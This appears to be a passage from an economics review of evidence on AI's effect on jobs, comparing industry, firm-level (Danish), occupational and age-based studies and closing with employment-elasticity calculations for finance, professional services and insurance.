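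The construction figure is an estimate of growth above a trend, so it depends on which trend is used. Subtracting the layoffs from the construction jobs would not give AI's net effect on employment. Goldman used a model to estimate that, as of June, AI-affected industries were losing a net of about 11,000 jobs a month.

The construction gains clearly follow industry, since data-centre spending creates work for electricians on those sites but not for those who rewire houses. The losses seem to follow occupation more. Goldman finds weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, most of which exist in many industries.

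Yet Goldman also finds a statistically significant pattern by industry. Outside manufacturing, subsectors that use more AI have had weaker payroll growth and higher unemployment. Computing and publishing are at the high end, with more than 60 per cent of firms using AI. The slump in software hiring, which had several causes besides AI, could therefore account for much of the pattern.

### The same industry test for computers and AI

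*AI and the Two Margins of Work*, by Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang, applies a similar test to the computing era and to the years since ChatGPT. Both authors work for the company micro1, and Esposito is also at Northeastern University.

The computing-era analysis ranks 84 American industries by exposure to automation, based on which occupations each industry employed in 1980 and how closely the decade's automation patents matched those occupations' work. It splits each industry's jobs between firms that existed before 1977 and firms that started later. The AI-era analysis ranks 72 industries by the share of tasks that a language model could help people do in half the time. It compares changes in employment at existing workplaces with jobs gained at new ones. Both analyses compare each industry only with others in the same broad sector.

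The table shows the employment change associated with one standard deviation more exposure, a typical difference between industries. The figures are percentages of the industry's employment in a base year (1978 or 2019), with standard errors in brackets. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| | 1978–82 | 1978–98 | Late 2022 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
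| Existing firms or workplaces | −4.95 (1.84) | −9.39 (6.57) | −1.09 (1.85) |
| New firms or workplaces | +0.82 (1.28) | +5.94 (7.17) | +0.24 (1.91) |
| Total | −4.13 (2.13) | −3.46 (9.77) | −0.85 (0.98) |

Only the early losses at existing firms are clear. By 1998 newer firms in exposed industries seem to have made up more than half of the shortfall, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. The early losses also coincided with a recession. American employers cut about 700,000 more jobs than they created in 1982, and industries with a lot of automatable work may have been more vulnerable.

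In the AI era, exposure is not significantly related to employment at either existing or new workplaces. The margin of error for total employment runs from a loss of about 2.8 per cent to a gain of 1.1 per cent, which rules out a collapse in exposed industries but not a modest decline.

Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that this result could mean either that AI has had no effect on employment or that its effect is still too gradual to detect. In their model, a sudden 50 per cent improvement in AI's efficiency immediately reduces paid hours by 4.6 per cent. If the same improvement is spread over seven years, existing businesses have time to expand and new ones to start hiring, so hours never fall by more than 0.23 per cent, which is too small a dip for payroll statistics to detect.

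Goldman most likely finds weaker payrolls where AI use is higher because of which industries it compares. Esposito and Zhang compare industries within the same sector, which removes general differences between sectors such as information and health care. In one supplementary test, they dropped this restriction and used a measure of how far AI can help people start firms in each industry. Employment at existing workplaces then looked weaker in the industries best suited to AI. They attribute this to sector trends, with retail, wholesale and information growing more slowly than health care and construction. The same trends may explain Goldman's result. AI could have caused part of them, but an ageing population and a building boom would have produced a similar ranking without it.

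### What happened at firms that adopted AI

Industry figures combine firms that use AI with firms that don't. Denmark has unusually good data for separating them. An official survey shows which firms first used AI in 2023, and a register records every wage payment each month. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) combined the two in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a study for Danmarks Nationalbank, the central bank. They estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021–22 and measured how far the firm later departed from it. Compared with similar firms that reported no AI use, adopters' employment was about 6 per cent below trend after two years and 11 per cent below by late 2025.

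The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, whose employment ended up about 15 per cent below trend. These firms hired less rather than laying people off, and wages did not change. Across all adopters, employment was 25 per cent below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7 per cent below in others. Large adopters kept their total headcount on trend but moved jobs from exposed occupations to others. A count of all employees at those firms would not have shown this change, as the occupation view predicts.

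Employment also fell relative to trend in Danish industries with high AI exposure, but AI adoption accounts for only about a quarter of that decline. The rest arises because these industries contain more firms that were shrinking whether or not they had adopted AI. Adoption's true share could be somewhat higher, because the estimate excludes any jobs that non-adopting firms lost when their customers moved to rivals using AI.

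Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap at adopters, and their extrapolated paths are a weak point. A firm that grew by 5 per cent a year in 2021–22, during the recovery from the pandemic, and by 2 per cent a year afterwards would be 8 per cent below its old path after three years of slower growth, even if it had never used AI. If adopters rebounded more strongly than other firms, they would fall further below their paths for the same reason. Employment followed the estimated paths closely before 2023, but this is weak evidence that the paths are reliable, because they were estimated from those same years.

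*Prompting Change*, an earlier presentation by Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), put the fall at about 8 per cent over two years. The estimate rose to about 14 per cent when they gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled adopters in size and pay. So differences in size and pay do not explain the gap, though differences in earlier growth still might.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used the same Danish wage register and found no such effect. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. Workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had the same trends in employment, hiring and departures as those that did not. Average effects on earnings and hours were very unlikely to exceed 2 per cent.

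| | Bonin and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| Data run to | Late 2025 | December 2024 |
| Who counts as an adopter | A firm that first reported using AI in 2023 | A workplace whose staff said in late 2024 that it encouraged chatbots |
| Compared with | Firms reporting no AI use, each measured against its own earlier path | Workplaces that did not encourage chatbots |
| Occupations | All | 11 highly exposed ones |
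| Employment gap | 6% after two years, 11% by late 2025 | None detected |

The extra year of data explains only part of the disagreement, because Bonin and colleagues already found a 6 per cent gap at about the time the other study's data end. The comparison groups may matter more. Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 40 per cent of surveyed workers whose employers had done nothing to promote AI had still used chatbots at work. If AI reduced hiring at those workplaces too, comparing them with workplaces that encouraged AI use would understate the effect. And if only small firms cut back, a sample that gives large employers a lot of weight could miss the decline.

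Humlum and Vestergaard also found changes in workers' tasks that employment figures cannot show. Among chatbot users, 85 per cent said they put the time they saved into other tasks. At workplaces that promoted the tools, about 17 per cent of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI's output. This supports the idea that AI acts on individual tasks.

International evidence conflicts with the Danish central bank's result more directly. A study of 41 countries by Bharat Chandar and Bouke Klein Teeselink, described in Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), found that companies using AI added more jobs than others. Over five years, senior employment at the companies using AI rose by 6.7 per cent and junior employment fell by 3 per cent. Growing companies have more money and more reason to adopt AI, so their growth may have begun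 before they adopted it. The Danish method subtracts growth that was already under way, which would lower its estimate.

Like the other study, the Danish study found a sharper decline among young, university-educated workers. In Sweden, *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) found that the age mix of employers' workforces shifted after generative AI arrived, without a matching fall in total demand for labour.

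### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence by age and occupation comes from the American payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by about 11 per cent since November 2022 in the two most exposed fifths and grown by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. A year earlier the gap had been 15 per cent.

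Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed fifths of occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent. A simple version of the occupation view does not easily explain this, because AI can do the same tasks whatever the worker's age. Beginners may do more of the work that AI can take over, or firms may adjust by leaving vacancies unfilled, which mostly hurts people looking for a first job. Hiring of young workers in exposed occupations did fall behind hiring in the least exposed ones, while departures fell at least as much. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Federal Reserve summary, likewise attributes the decline mainly to fewer people entering work from outside the workforce, not to layoffs.

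To test whether the software slump was responsible, Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed all firms in the information sector and in computer systems design, where most of AI's software producers are. The gap shrank only slightly. Excluding programmers and other computer occupations also barely changed it. This is strong evidence that the pattern extends well beyond AI's producers, and it counts against the idea that they cut jobs first. A young customer-service agent at a retailer seems to be affected about as much as one at a software company.

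A stricter test compares exposed and less exposed occupations inside the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm or industry equally. Young workers' employment still tends to fall in the exposed occupations, but the precision of the estimates varies with the sample. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the update, that these estimates have become more sensitive to the method. The evidence that occupation matters within a firm is therefore suggestive, and weaker than the evidence from estimates that exclude technology firms.

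Education is the most serious rival to AI as an explanation. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the difference to 9 points. In a larger sample of firms followed only since 2021, the same control reduced it from 19 points to 6, which was no longer statistically significant. Graduates who studied during the pandemic may have learned less, making employers reluctant to hire them. But AI could also have reduced demand for graduates, because it is good at reproducing knowledge that people learn from textbooks, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

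Remote work is another possible explanation, since jobs people can do from home are often ones AI can help with. Some research based on online profiles and job advertisements finds that remote work explains much of the apparent effect of AI. In the ADP data, however, controlling for remote work reduces the difference only from 18 to 15 points.

The pandemic also distorts the starting point. Exposed occupations gained 13 points on the others by mid-2020 and have since lost 30, so nearly half of the later decline reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 points are harder to explain that way, because the relative decline continued for more than three years after that gain had disappeared.

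National surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed in the ADP sample, but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a difference that could be due to chance. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the 19 per cent figure is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how large it is nationwide.

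Among young workers, the pattern also appears in industry data from government payroll records. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, examined combinations of industry and state. In the most exposed fifth of these, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries held steady. In most sectors, higher exposure was associated with fewer young hires. Some of the trends had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic, and changes in interest rates may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline.

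This result can be true even though Esposito and Zhang found no clear losses in exposed industries. If people aged 22 to 24 hold 7 per cent of an industry's jobs, a 12 per cent fall in their employment reduces the industry's total by about 0.8 per cent. The standard error on Esposito and Zhang's total is larger than that, so their test could easily miss a serious decline in entry-level work.

### Comparing the same occupation across industries

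If industry hardly matters, people in the same occupation should fare similarly wherever they work. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It distinguishes execution, or producing a first version of something (such as writing code), from evaluation, or judging whether something is right (such as auditing accounts). Gan used a language model to score 19,265 descriptions of work tasks on a scale from execution to evaluation, and checked a sample against scores from four human raters.

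Gan then tested whether occupations with a lot of execution shrank faster in industries that had adopted AI before ChatGPT, comparing each occupation with itself in other industries and allowing for each industry's overall growth. These occupations did fare worse in 2022–25 in sectors where more firms had used AI in 2017. Where a sector's AI use was one standard deviation higher, an occupation with one standard deviation more execution grew half a percentage point a year more slowly than elsewhere.

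Several further results undermine that finding. The difference was about as large in 2016–19, though too imprecise to be significant, and close to zero over 2019–25 as a whole. It also disappeared when Gan allowed for how much specialised software each sector used. Gan found no significant difference among 198 more narrowly defined industries, or when actual AI adoption in 2025–26 replaced the earlier measures.

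This gives the occupation view some support, because knowing how much AI an industry used adds little once the occupation is known. The support is limited because the test controls for each industry's overall growth, which removes any effect AI has on all of an industry's jobs at once. For example, if lower prices attracted customers and this raised employment evenly across a law firm or a bank, the test would not detect it.

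Gan also raises a problem for the occupation view. White-collar occupations that involve a lot of execution have grown more slowly in every period since 2012, with no clear break after 2022. Most of the difference is between broad families of occupations, such as office support and health care, rather than between similar occupations within a family. Computers, offshoring and an ageing population could all have produced this difference.

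The results for conventional AI exposure are similar but more compatible with an effect. In 2016–19, an occupation with 10 percentage points more exposure grew about 0.6 points a year more slowly than others with similar kinds of work. The difference narrowed to 0.35 points in the pandemic years, 2019–22, and widened to 0.9 points in 2022–25. The 2022–25 figure differs significantly from the 2019–22 figure, but not from the 2016–19 one. The change therefore looks sharper in a comparison that starts in 2019 than in one that starts in 2016.

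Gan's separate test of young workers found no effect, which appears to contradict the ADP figures. But the test used a household survey to measure the share of young people in the labour force who had a job. This measure leaves out graduates who gave up looking for work, and someone who failed to become a programmer and took a job in a café would count as employed. If AI mainly reduces entry into particular occupations, the test would miss most of the effect.

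### What happened to employment elasticity

Most of these studies track jobs but not output, so they cannot show whether employment elasticity has fallen. Similar job growth can go with very different elasticities, as it did in American and European retail in the 1990s.

The Danish results also don't show whether output fell along with employment. If adopters' output stayed on its old path while employment ended 11 per cent below its own, output per worker would be about 12 per cent higher than expected. If output also fell short by 11 per cent, AI would have saved no labour. The firms' accounts stop in 2024 and are too imprecise to show how much output changed. About half of the adopters said that AI had not yet been profitable, which is a reason to doubt that all of them became that much more productive.

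Among AI producers, American software publishers had an elasticity of 0.08 in 2022–25. In two industries that adopt AI heavily, the ten-year average for 2015–25 was 0.65 (finance and insurance) and 0.47 (professional, scientific and technical services), based on official figures on jobs and sales. Only the last three of those years followed ChatGPT's release, but the averages can still be used to check roughly how far elasticity could have fallen. If output grew at a steady pace throughout, the ten-year figure is 70% of the 2015–22 elasticity plus 30% of the 2022–25 elasticity.

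| Assumed elasticity in 2022–25 | Elasticity needed in 2015–22, finance and insurance | Elasticity needed in 2015–22, professional services |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the ten-year average | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Half the ten-year average | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| 0.08, as at software publishers | 0.89 | 0.64 |

A fall as steep as the one in software looks unlikely in finance, because it would mean that banks and insurers had earlier hired almost in step with output. That would be surprising after decades of replacing clerks with computers. A steep fall remains possible in professional services, where it would imply an earlier elasticity of 0.64, which is easier to believe. These calculations would change if output growth had been much faster before or after 2022.

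Insurance may have changed more recently. American insurers cut jobs by 3 per cent in the year to October 2026, so their employment elasticity was negative if their output grew at all. With output growth of 2 per cent, it would be −1.5. The elasticity would cover only one year, and it would not show whether the jobs lost were those of claims clerks, programmers or new graduates.
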